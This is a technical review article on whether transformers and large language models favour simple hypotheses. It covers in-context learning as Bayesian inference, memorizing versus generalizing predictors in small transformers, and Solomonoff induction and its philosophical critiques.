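A trained model could favour simple hypotheses whatever its architecture favoured before training. Goldblum and colleagues used number sequences to test this in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They built formulas from the number 2, the position $i$, addition, multiplication and whole-number division, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. They limited every sequence to 30 digit tokens and recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to it.

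The probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity, as it would under a simplicity prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did. These results don't show where the preference comes from, though. Simple sequences are probably common in human text, and the simplest ones, such as 2, 2, 2, require only copying. The test also compares different sequences, rather than different rules that fit the same examples.

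Sun and Saparov tested the choice between rules more directly. They built worlds of nested categories with invented names, so a model couldn't use real facts. In one, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. Three separate hypotheses, that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy, would explain just as much.

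They scored answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation, while strong accuracy requires an exact match with the simplest set. The quality score is

$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}$$

where $H$ is the proposed set of hypotheses, $H^*$ is the simplest set, and $n(h)$ is the number of times hypothesis $h$ helps to explain an observation. The score is zero if $H$ leaves anything unexplained. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" explains three observations and scores 1. The three separate hypotheses explain one observation each and score 1/3. When three human judges chose the best of three candidate answers to each question, the highest quality score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a rule based on length matched it 51% of the time.

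The worlds had one to four levels of categories. When there were several hypotheses to find, a model received 9 facts on average and had to find 3 hypotheses in the smallest worlds, compared with 47 facts and between 6 and 7 hypotheses in the largest. Most models scored above 80% in the smallest worlds but below 50% with one more level. At four levels, every model in the basic comparison still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. Eight worked examples from worlds of the same size helped somewhat in the larger worlds.

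A revised version of the study added two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4. Both consistently outperformed Llama3-70B, and their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in smaller worlds. Their strong accuracy was notably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the study, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

The gap between weak and strong accuracy is better evidence about simplicity than the overall decline, because a model that loses track of 47 facts will fail on every measure. Some errors suggest only a weak preference for simple explanations. Models sometimes restated the observations as hypotheses, or gave the general rule and then added a special case the rule already covered. However, the sample prompt requires only hypotheses that "explain all observations", not the fewest such hypotheses. The test therefore measures whether models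 give the simplest explanation without being told to, and they might do better if the prompt included that instruction.

### Which kind of simplicity?

The tests on GPT-2 measured repetition or compressibility, and the test on GPT-3 measured the length of an arithmetic formula. None of them measured Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the binary digits of pi come from a short program but would not count as simple on any of these measures. The results therefore support a preference for certain obvious patterns, which is much narrower than a preference for short programs in general.

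For transformers trained on strings of bits, low sensitivity is the best-supported definition of simplicity, since it correctly predicts which parity task is harder. It can't distinguish between the two ALTA programs, because they compute the same function and so have the same sensitivity. For those programs, the number of layers is a better predictor of what transformers learn than the number of rules. In the fictional worlds, simplicity means explaining the observations with as few hypotheses as possible, and models did not reliably prefer such explanations.

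"Repeat the first word" probably takes a shorter program and fewer steps than the alphabetical rule, so a bias towards either kind of simplicity would lead a model to answer "pillow". But training had a much larger effect in GPT-2, which suggests that familiarity with repetition in text matters at least as much as the architecture.

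## Memorizing the training tasks or learning the general rule

A model that answers "pillow" may be recognising a task that appeared many times in training, or using a more general method that would also work on new tasks. We can't tell which from a single correct answer. Researchers have mostly studied the difference in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they can count the training tasks and calculate the best possible predictions.

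### Inferring the task from the prompt

One influential theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means giving each hypothesis a starting probability and then reweighting it by how well it predicted the data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the idea to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one underlying concept, such as a topic or a format, so a model that predicts the text well has to infer the concept from what came earlier. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the model can infer it in the same way:

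$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $y$ is the next token and $c$ runs over the possible concepts. The prediction under each concept is weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset around such concepts, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context. As in real language models, the results depended on the order of the examples.

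The theory does not specify whether the concepts in the sum are only the tasks in the training data or every task of the same general kind.

### Two ideal predictors and an urn

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used urns to make this choice precise in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. Each training sequence records the colours of balls drawn from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The model has to predict the next colour.

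Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. An ideal memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training, so it averages the two urns' proportions, weighted by how probable each urn is. A generalizing predictor assumes instead that the current task comes from the whole family the training tasks were drawn from. If that family contains every possible mix of colours, all equally likely, the best prediction is again Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each colour.

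Suppose the first four draws are three reds and a blue. Each red makes the mostly red urn four times as likely relative to the other (0.8/0.2), and each blue makes it four times less likely, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the mostly red urn. The memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or 76%. The generalizing predictor gives it (3+1)/(4+2), or 67%.

| Draws so far | Memorizing predictor: next is red | Generalizing predictor: next is red |
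|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 red, 1 blue | 76% | 67% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 80% | 60% |

If the balls come from the mostly red training urn, the memorizing predictor's estimate of the share of red balls is close to the truth after four draws. But if they come from a new urn that is 60% red, the estimate never gets close, because more draws only increase the probability the predictor assigns to the wrong urn.

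"Memorizing" is slightly misleading here, since this predictor doesn't store particular sequences and still uses the prompt to identify the urn. The word is closer to its ordinary meaning in settings such as Chan and colleagues' labelled handwritten characters, where the memorizing predictor uses stored labels instead of the examples in the prompt. This is in-weights learning.

### More tasks help, and more training can hurt

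In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The model saw up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ was the dot product of $w$ and $x$ plus noise, and had to predict $y$ for each new $x$.

With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it did better and better on new tasks, and eventually almost matched the generalizing predictor. (In this setting, that is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that also pulls the coefficients towards zero.)

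When the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, training longer, with more sequences per task, moved the model towards the memorizing predictor, as one would expect. Above that threshold, longer training surprisingly moved the model towards ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. The model also outperformed a memorizing predictor that the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount, so it was doing more than storing a blurry version of its tasks.

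A model may also learn the general rule only temporarily. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reused the handwritten characters of Chan and colleagues, with only bursty sequences and fixed labels, so a model could always answer correctly from either the context or its weights. The earlier study had stopped at 500,000 training steps, while in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then faded as in-weights learning slowly replaced it, while the training loss kept falling.

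Making the model deeper didn't prevent the fading. Using more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. Wurgaft and colleagues call the pattern transient generalization.

Training loss alone can't explain these results. If only loss mattered, we wouldn't expect a model that could memorize its training tasks to learn a general rule that does worse on them. Limited capacity doesn't explain the general rule either, because the model later memorizes the tasks.

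### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both findings by applying Bayesian inference to training itself. They treat the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$ as two hypotheses, and describe the trained model as a blend:

$$h = p_M\,M + (1-p_M)\,G$$

The weight $p_M$ depends on how strongly the training data support $M$ and on how plausible $M$ was to begin with. Two assumptions determine both factors.

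The first is that loss falls as a power of training time, $L(N) \approx L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of steps. This is a common pattern in neural networks, and it means that later steps teach the model less than earlier ones. An ideal learner would get the same evidence from each new batch of sequences, so its total evidence would be proportional to $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues let the total grow only as $N^{1-\alpha}$, which is what one gets by adding up $A/n^{\alpha}$ over all the steps. (This is closer to a modelling choice than a proof, because the sum adds up the excess loss that remains at each step, and that isn't the same thing as evidence for one predictor over the other.)

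The other assumption is a simplicity prior. A predictor $Q$ starts with a weight of $2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, where $K(Q)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity and the exponent $\beta$ allows for the difference between a short program and something a transformer finds easy to implement. The log-odds of $M$ against $G$ are then

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C, \qquad p_M = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

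where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, $\gamma$ is a scale factor, and $\Delta C = \ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})$ is how much more complex it is. The complexity term stays the same throughout training while the loss term grows, so a simpler predictor has the advantage early on and a better-fitting one has it later. The two are level when $\eta = 0$, which happens at

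$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For illustration, let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\Delta L = 0.1$. With a complexity gap of 10, the crossover comes at (10/0.1)² = 10,000 steps. Doubling the gap to 20 quadruples this to 40,000 steps.

| Steps | Loss term | Weight on memorizing, complexity gap 10 | Weight on memorizing, complexity gap 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
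| 2,500 | 5 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.005% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 20 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 62,500 | 25 | almost 100% | 99.3% |

The switch is fairly quick once it begins, because the weight depends on $\eta$ through an exponential.

Adding training tasks delays the crossover for two reasons. The complexity gap grows, because a program for the memorizing predictor has to list the contents of every urn. The loss gap also shrinks, because with thousands of urns, one will usually be close to any new urn, so the two predictors nearly agree. If the complexity gap stayed at 20 while the loss gap fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the crossover would move from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If the loss gap fell to zero, the crossover would never happen.

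This accounts for both findings. With few training tasks, the model memorizes almost from the start. With a moderate number, it generalizes first and memorizes later. With many, training ends before the crossover, so the model seems to have learned the general rule permanently.

On this view, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found depends partly on training time. They had tested this by training small models four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues reply with models that had seen 256 or 512 regression tasks and still generalized after 100,000 steps. The models' predictions were getting closer to those of both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, but they were approaching the memorizing one faster. This shows that a model can drift towards memorization while still getting closer to the general rule, but not that a model trained on 30,000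 tasks would ever switch from generalizing to memorizing.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task with labelled items. They trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks for each of 72 combinations of task type, context length, number of dimensions and model width. For each combination, they fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the training conditions and holding out the rest.

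The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions. In regression, it explained 97% of their variation on average ($R^2 = 0.97$). In classification, it agreed with them 92% of the time, and for urns the rank correlation was 0.97. Both exponents were needed, because the formula penalised complexity far too heavily without $\beta$ and predicted that the models would memorize much too early without $\alpha$.

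The crossover time grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as the formula also predicted, although the last two crossings, in the longest runs, deviated from the predicted curve. The theory doesn't explain why many models trained with a constant learning rate got stuck partway to the memorizing predictor. It also doesn't cover the very beginning of training, when a model resembles neither predictor, because the formula, taken literally, implies that an untrained network generalizes perfectly.

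Larger models seemed to penalize complexity less. As the researchers widened the MLP block from 32 to 512 units, the fitted $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially and the models memorized more. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or width to their small model raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalized. Even the larger models in these experiments were small, however, so the results don't establish that frontier models are especially prone to memorizing their tasks.

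Another limitation is that training fixes the blend's weight, $p_M$, and the prompt doesn't change it. An ideal Bayesian who was unsure whether the current urn was one of the training urns would also update on that question, and would move towards the generalizing predictor if the draws matched none of them. A fixed weight is therefore most likely to be wrong on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, and they name new tasks as an important extension.

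### Four predictors and their circuits

The formula describes what a model predicts without saying how. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside two-layer transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains with ten states. Each training set contained a fixed number of chains, and a model could either identify the current chain or estimate its probabilities afresh. In both cases it could use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four predictors:

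| | From single states | From neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Recognise the chain by how often each state occurs | Recognise the chain by which states follow which |
| Generalizing | Predict states by their overall frequency | Predict what has followed the current state so far |

By ablating one connection at a time, the researchers found a separate circuit for each predictor. The best generalizing predictor, at the bottom right, used an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. The best memorizing predictor used a circuit they call a task recognition head:

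1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP block turns each neighbouring pair into a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector that identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP block combines the task vector with the current state and recalls the probabilities stored for that chain.

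When the researchers patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain. This is good evidence that the vector does what the researchers claim.

All the models began by using overall frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorize, while with more, they suddenly formed an induction head and generalized. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a competition like the one between memorized pairs and induction heads, in which the circuit that gets ahead weakens the other's training signal. The circuit that leads early can therefore win even if the other would eventually have performed better.

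Two experiments tested this. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalization. Speeding up memorization, by giving the second MLP block the identity of the current chain, raised that number about tenfold.

A second threshold seems to lie at around 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, generalization was transient, and the time until the model began to memorize rose more and more steeply as the number of chains approached the upper threshold. Above it, the researchers think, the network generalizes indefinitely because it can't store and retrieve enough chains for memorizing to help. No run could confirm that generalization lasts indefinitely, and the 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, though a different method gave a similar figure of about 5,000. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last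 MLP block cut the equivalent threshold by a factor of ten. The bottleneck therefore seems to be more in recalling a chain's probabilities than in recognising the chain.

This is hard to explain with a theory that has only a loss term and a complexity term. Slowing one circuit moved the lower threshold, although it changes neither predictor's loss nor the length of its program. The formula also predicts that memorization will eventually win whenever it has a lower loss, and it sets no limit on what the network can store. Still, the two accounts agree on the main pattern, and Gautam Reddy co-wrote both papers. The formula may summarize the behaviour well, with "complexity" standing for both how slowly a circuit forms and how much it has to hold.

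Finding a function vector that encodes a task in a language model also doesn't show whether the model is recalling a memorized task or has worked out a new one. In the stripped-down model, the same kind of circuit learned to generalize when the vector was large enough and the chains were varied enough.

### Is compressed code a good measure of complexity?

To estimate $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any data it needed, compressed the two together with each of four compression programs, and took the smallest compressed size.

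This estimate is a reasonable upper limit on program length, but it may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a transformer. It leaves out the code of the predictors' software library, so an operation that is easy in Python counts as easy for the network. The estimate clearly failed in three of the classification conditions, where the transformers memorized small sets of items much more readily than the formula predicted, apparently because storing a few labels is easier for them than copying from the context. The researchers disclose that they multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five in those conditions to correct for this.

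For the urns and the regression tasks, most of the change in $K$ comes from the table of tasks that the memorizing predictor must store. Another measure that grew with the size of this table might fit about as well. So the good fit is solid evidence that having to store more tasks counts against memorization, but much weaker evidence that transformers prefer short programs in general.

The tasks are also very simple, and two predictors describe most of the models' behavior. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that language has no agreed list of tasks to count, so nobody can say which side of a threshold a language model is on. Their results do suggest that a moderate variety of tasks can be enough for a model to learn the general rule, because the threshold only doubled each time they doubled the number of dimensions, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

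### Are large language models consistent Bayesians?

People disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian partly because they mean different things by "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call their high-diversity models "non-Bayesian" because the models depart from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that the same behaviour is Bayesian if the prior covers the whole family of tasks, or favours simple predictors. That is fair, but a theory is hard to refute if its proponents can choose the prior after seeing the results. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't depend much on the prior.

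Suppose a model has seen 50 draws from an urn and gives red a probability of 60%. Now let the model make up another 25 draws and ask it again. The invented draws contain no new information, so over many repetitions its average answer should still be 60%. Formally, for every $j \geq 1$,

$$P(X_{n+1} = k \mid \text{data}) = P(X_{n+j} = k \mid \text{data})$$

This is the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the draws as irrelevant must have it, whatever its prior.

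Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With sequences of zeros and ones, most models passed when they saw 50 values and generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in some cases. Failures were more common when they generated 100 values. With numbers from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

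Long runs are a harsh test of a model that only approximates Bayesian inference. If the model had a 1% chance of going astray at each step, its chance of doing so at least once would be 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point, and kept most of their tests short because of it. The failures on short runs are therefore more damaging than those on long runs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesians, since reordering the examples can change their predictions. They measure how much worse the models' predictions are than ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 zeros and ones, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the ideal, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits higher. Both figures include a small correction that stops any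 probability from reaching zero. For comparison, the log loss for predicting a fair coin is one bit per flip.

With 256 observations, though, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. The model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to plain counting, and the difference was largest with few examples, where the choice of method matters most. This is better evidence for a Bayesian description of the next prediction. It does less to address Falck and colleagues' practical worry about using a model to fill in many missing patients in a clinical trial, where small errors can build up.

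More capable models may also be more consistent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a method of stabilising a model's predictions so that they have the martingale property, which suggests that models do not already have it.

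## Does a simplicity preference explain why induction works?

Every learner needs a bias, and a bias helps only if it suits the data. A popular explanation for the success of neural networks is that they favour simple functions and that the world happens to be simple. The argument goes like this:

1. Among the functions that fit their training data, neural networks favour simple ones.
2. The regularities behind real data are simple in the same sense.
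3. So networks tend to find functions that also hold for new cases.

For transformers, the first premise holds for some kinds of simplicity, such as low sensitivity to changes in the input, but is doubtful for others, such as having a short program. The argument's weak point is therefore the phrase "in the same sense." A very short program can compute the parity of 40 bits, yet transformers struggle to learn it, so a world full of such regularities could be simple but still hard for a transformer to learn. Even if the premises use "simple" in one sense throughout, they don't guarantee the conclusion, because the bias also has to rank simple rules correctly. For example, "repeat the first word" and the alphabetical rule are both simple and both fit the ABA prompt.

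### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious attempt to connect simplicity with successful prediction is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Imagine a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the probability that the output starts with a sequence $x$ as

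$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The probability that $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$. Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs print something starting with 0101. One is 5 bits long and continues with 0, and the other two are 8 bits long and continue with 1. Their weights are 8/256, 1/256 and 1/256, so the next digit is 0 with probability 80%.

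Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns any computable pattern, including random ones with computable probabilities. If $\mu$ gives the true probabilities, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the total squared error over infinitely many predictions is at most 693. The errors therefore have to shrink towards zero.

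No computer can make these predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in the philosophical review *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that generates a sequence of zeros and ones the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor on the sequence so far and writes down a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, so every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A transformer is computable, so it can't have Solomonoff's guarantee.

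Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes the ideal predictor reliable. If a mixture gives some hypothesis a starting weight of $w$, its total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. With a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. The guarantee requires only that every computable hypothesis get *some* weight, so the weights don't have to be based on program length. They can't ignore length entirely, because infinitely many weights that add up to one must eventually become tiny, but the shortest programs don't have to get the largest weights.

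### Grue and the choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this problem in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

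Whether the definition of "grue" is more complicated than that of "green" because it mentions a date depends on which words a language starts with. We define "grue" as "green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise". People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise) would need the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise".

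A simplicity prior depends on the language used to write the rules. Suppose the green rule takes 5 bits in one programming language and the grue rule takes 15. The prior then favours green by 1,024 to 1. In a language with "grue" built in, the odds could be reversed. Examining emeralds before 2030 would not change the odds in either language, because both rules predict that those emeralds will be green.

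Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. Since it doesn't grow with $x$, the difference per symbol approaches zero as $x$ gets longer.

This helps much less with short data. A difference of 100 bits is small for a translation program, but it changes a rule's prior weight by a factor of $2^{100}$. Overcoming it would take 100 observations that are each twice as probable under the right rule as under the wrong one. The ABA prompt has only two examples. Sterkenburg adds that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the average complexities per symbol that they assign to the data converge as the data grows, but if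 we fix the data first, we can choose two languages that assign it complexities as far apart as we like.

Perhaps only strange programming languages give different measures of simplicity. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, cite evidence that complexity estimates based on small "natural" machines generally converge. This is a decent practical reply, since nobody has to use a language built on predicates like "grue". But Solomonoff's guarantee holds equally for every universal language, so, as Sterkenburg argues, choosing a natural one needs a separate justification, which would be a justification for a particular inductive bias. People also designed the languages that seem natural to them, so agreement among these languages may partly reflect what people had already learned about the world.

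### Training networks on random programs

Solomonoff's sum is impossible to compute, but it is fairly easy to sample from it by feeding random programs to a universal computer and recording the output. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict such output. They proved that a network with unlimited capacity, data and training would converge to Solomonoff's predictions as the limits on program length, running time and output length were lifted.

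The experiment had tight limits. The researchers generated random programs in a universal language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols. They trained five architectures, including transformers and LSTMs, in three sizes. The largest transformer had six layers.

Larger networks generally predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a benchmark computed from shortened versions of the programs that produced the sequences, even though the networks never saw those programs. The researchers call this benchmark loose. Transformers trained only on this data also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment with Markov chains whose memory length varied, the largest transformer matched the best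 possible predictor, a Bayesian mixture that can be computed exactly.

Still, the networks are a long way from universal prediction. Transformers trained on the Markov chains or the algorithmic tasks failed when the researchers tested them on sequences four times as long as those in training. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the position encoding may be the cause, because the codes for positions beyond 256 never appeared in training. If so, the failure is less informative about transformers in general. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee universality and that random programs rarely produce the kinds of tasks people care about.

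They partly addressed the second problem by changing the probabilities of the programs, which yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such a change produces another Solomonoff prior, based on a different universal machine. Engineers can therefore use the dependence on language, which troubles philosophers, to tune the prior towards the tasks they want.

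### Do ordinary transformers approximate the ideal?

Young and Witbrock hypothesise that ordinary transformers already approximate Solomonoff induction, and do so better than any other existing method of sequence prediction. In support, they cite proofs that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a randomly initialised network contains smaller networks that could do about as well as the whole if trained alone. They suggest that a random network may contain something close to every program, and that training gives more weight to the relevant ones.

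This evidence mostly concerns what networks *can* represent. Solomonoff induction also requires weighting programs by length, and neither finding shows that transformers do this. The ALTA experiments suggest they don't, since trained transformers behaved like the parity program with more rules and fewer layers. Young and Witbrock discuss several problems, including limited memory and experiments in which transformers generalised worse on tasks that need more powerful kinds of computation. One of their fallback hypotheses is that transformers mix simpler machines, such as automata with a fixed number of states. This hypothesis fits the evidence better but drops the claim of universality.

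Solomonoff's predictor also lacks the separate training stage that language models have. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds one by placing a prior over all machines and updating it on a training set. This is a better idealisation of how language models learn, but it doesn't establish that they approximate the ideal.

It is also hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Sterkenburg points out that, with a suitable choice of universal machine and finite limits, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. To have content, the hypothesis must specify the machine, or at least a test that some predictors would fail.

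Zenil and colleagues ran such a test on 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences from a class of 177,591 small programs that print the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a simple competitor that estimates probabilities by counting digits. A mixture that gives the competitor a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the competitor and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

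They conclude that language models don't estimate Solomonoff induction. The results for the models that kept falling further behind are good evidence for this, at least over 256 digits. The results for the three best models are less clear, because a mixture that gave the competitor a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192 could also end up 7 to 13 bits behind. Some of the shortfall may also arise because the models gave probability to characters other than the three digits, which has more to do with recognising the format than with weighing programs.

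Even a predictor that closely approximates Solomonoff induction might be unreliable on a particular task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose expected total log loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal. Averaged over tasks according to the prior, the extra squared error is at most $\eta \ln 2$. On a single task with prior weight $w$, it can be on the order of $\eta/w$. If $\eta = 0.01$ and the task's weight is one in a million, the average is at most about 0.007, but the extra error on that task could be around 10,000.

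The worst case comes from openings that are very unlikely under the ideal mixture. If a predictor guesses at random after such an opening, its average score barely drops, but on a task that always starts with that opening, it guesses at random for a long time. A predictor can therefore do well on a broad benchmark and still predict very badly on a rare kind of problem. Changing the universal language can also multiply the approximation term in the average-case bound by up to $4^c$, which is about a million when $c$ is 10 bits.

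### Describing, predicting and justifying

"Networks have a simplicity bias" can be a description of their bias, a prediction about their behaviour or a reason to trust them.

Almost any predictor can be described as preferring simplicity. A predictor that assigns probabilities defines a code in which a sequence $x$ has length $-\log_2 P(x)$, so the sequences it considers probable have short codes. If a model gives "pillow" a probability of 95% and "engine" 3%, their code lengths are 0.07 and 5.1 bits. Swapping the probabilities would make "engine" the simpler answer. Sterkenburg concludes that every predictor has *some* simplicity bias. He applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights favour functions that a common type of compression algorithm can shorten. He considers the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating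 it as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior.

The claim becomes a testable prediction once someone fixes the measure of simplicity in advance. On the two parity tasks, for example, program length gave the wrong prediction and sensitivity gave the right one. Such predictions don't depend on whether the measure is natural or universal. A transformer's architecture and training give it a definite bias, and part of researchers' task is to discover the language in which that bias looks simple.

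Justification is harder. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) compares the new explanations with classical learning theory, which has a theorem about the simplicity of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. If the class isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data, then with enough examples, error on the training data is probably close to error on new data. For example, with 1,000 candidate functions and 10,000 examples, a standard bound puts the gap below 2.4 percentage points for all of them at once, with 95% probability, however complicated the individual functions are.

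Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that this justifies giving up some fit for simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple. (The theory does assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, which is part of what Hume thought needed justifying.)

This justification doesn't apply to modern networks. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can fit completely random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions these networks can represent is far too flexible for the theorem to help. According to newer explanations, training picks a simple function from this huge class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no comparable theorem connects an individual function's simplicity to its success on new data, and that the name "Occam's razor" makes this gap easy to miss.

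Some theorems come close to showing that a simplicity preference explains why induction works. If we choose a code before seeing the data, we can prove a bound on the error of any function that is short in that code. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are short, which is an assumption about the problem. The theorem doesn't explain why the code we chose would make those functions short.

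A preference for short programs helps prediction when short programs generate the data. Zenil and colleagues took 48 rules from a set of 11,250, showed several predictors the first 16 bits each rule produced, and scored their predictions of the next 64. Predictions that gave equal weight to every rule fitting the first 16 bits were 74.8% accurate, while those that weighted the rules by program length were 65.4% accurate. The researchers chose equal numbers of rules from four families instead of sampling short programs more often, so short programs had no special advantage. The result therefore doesn't show that a simplicity preference fails in general, and a predictor using another complexity measure identified the exact rule 37.5% of the time, against 16.7% for equal weighting.

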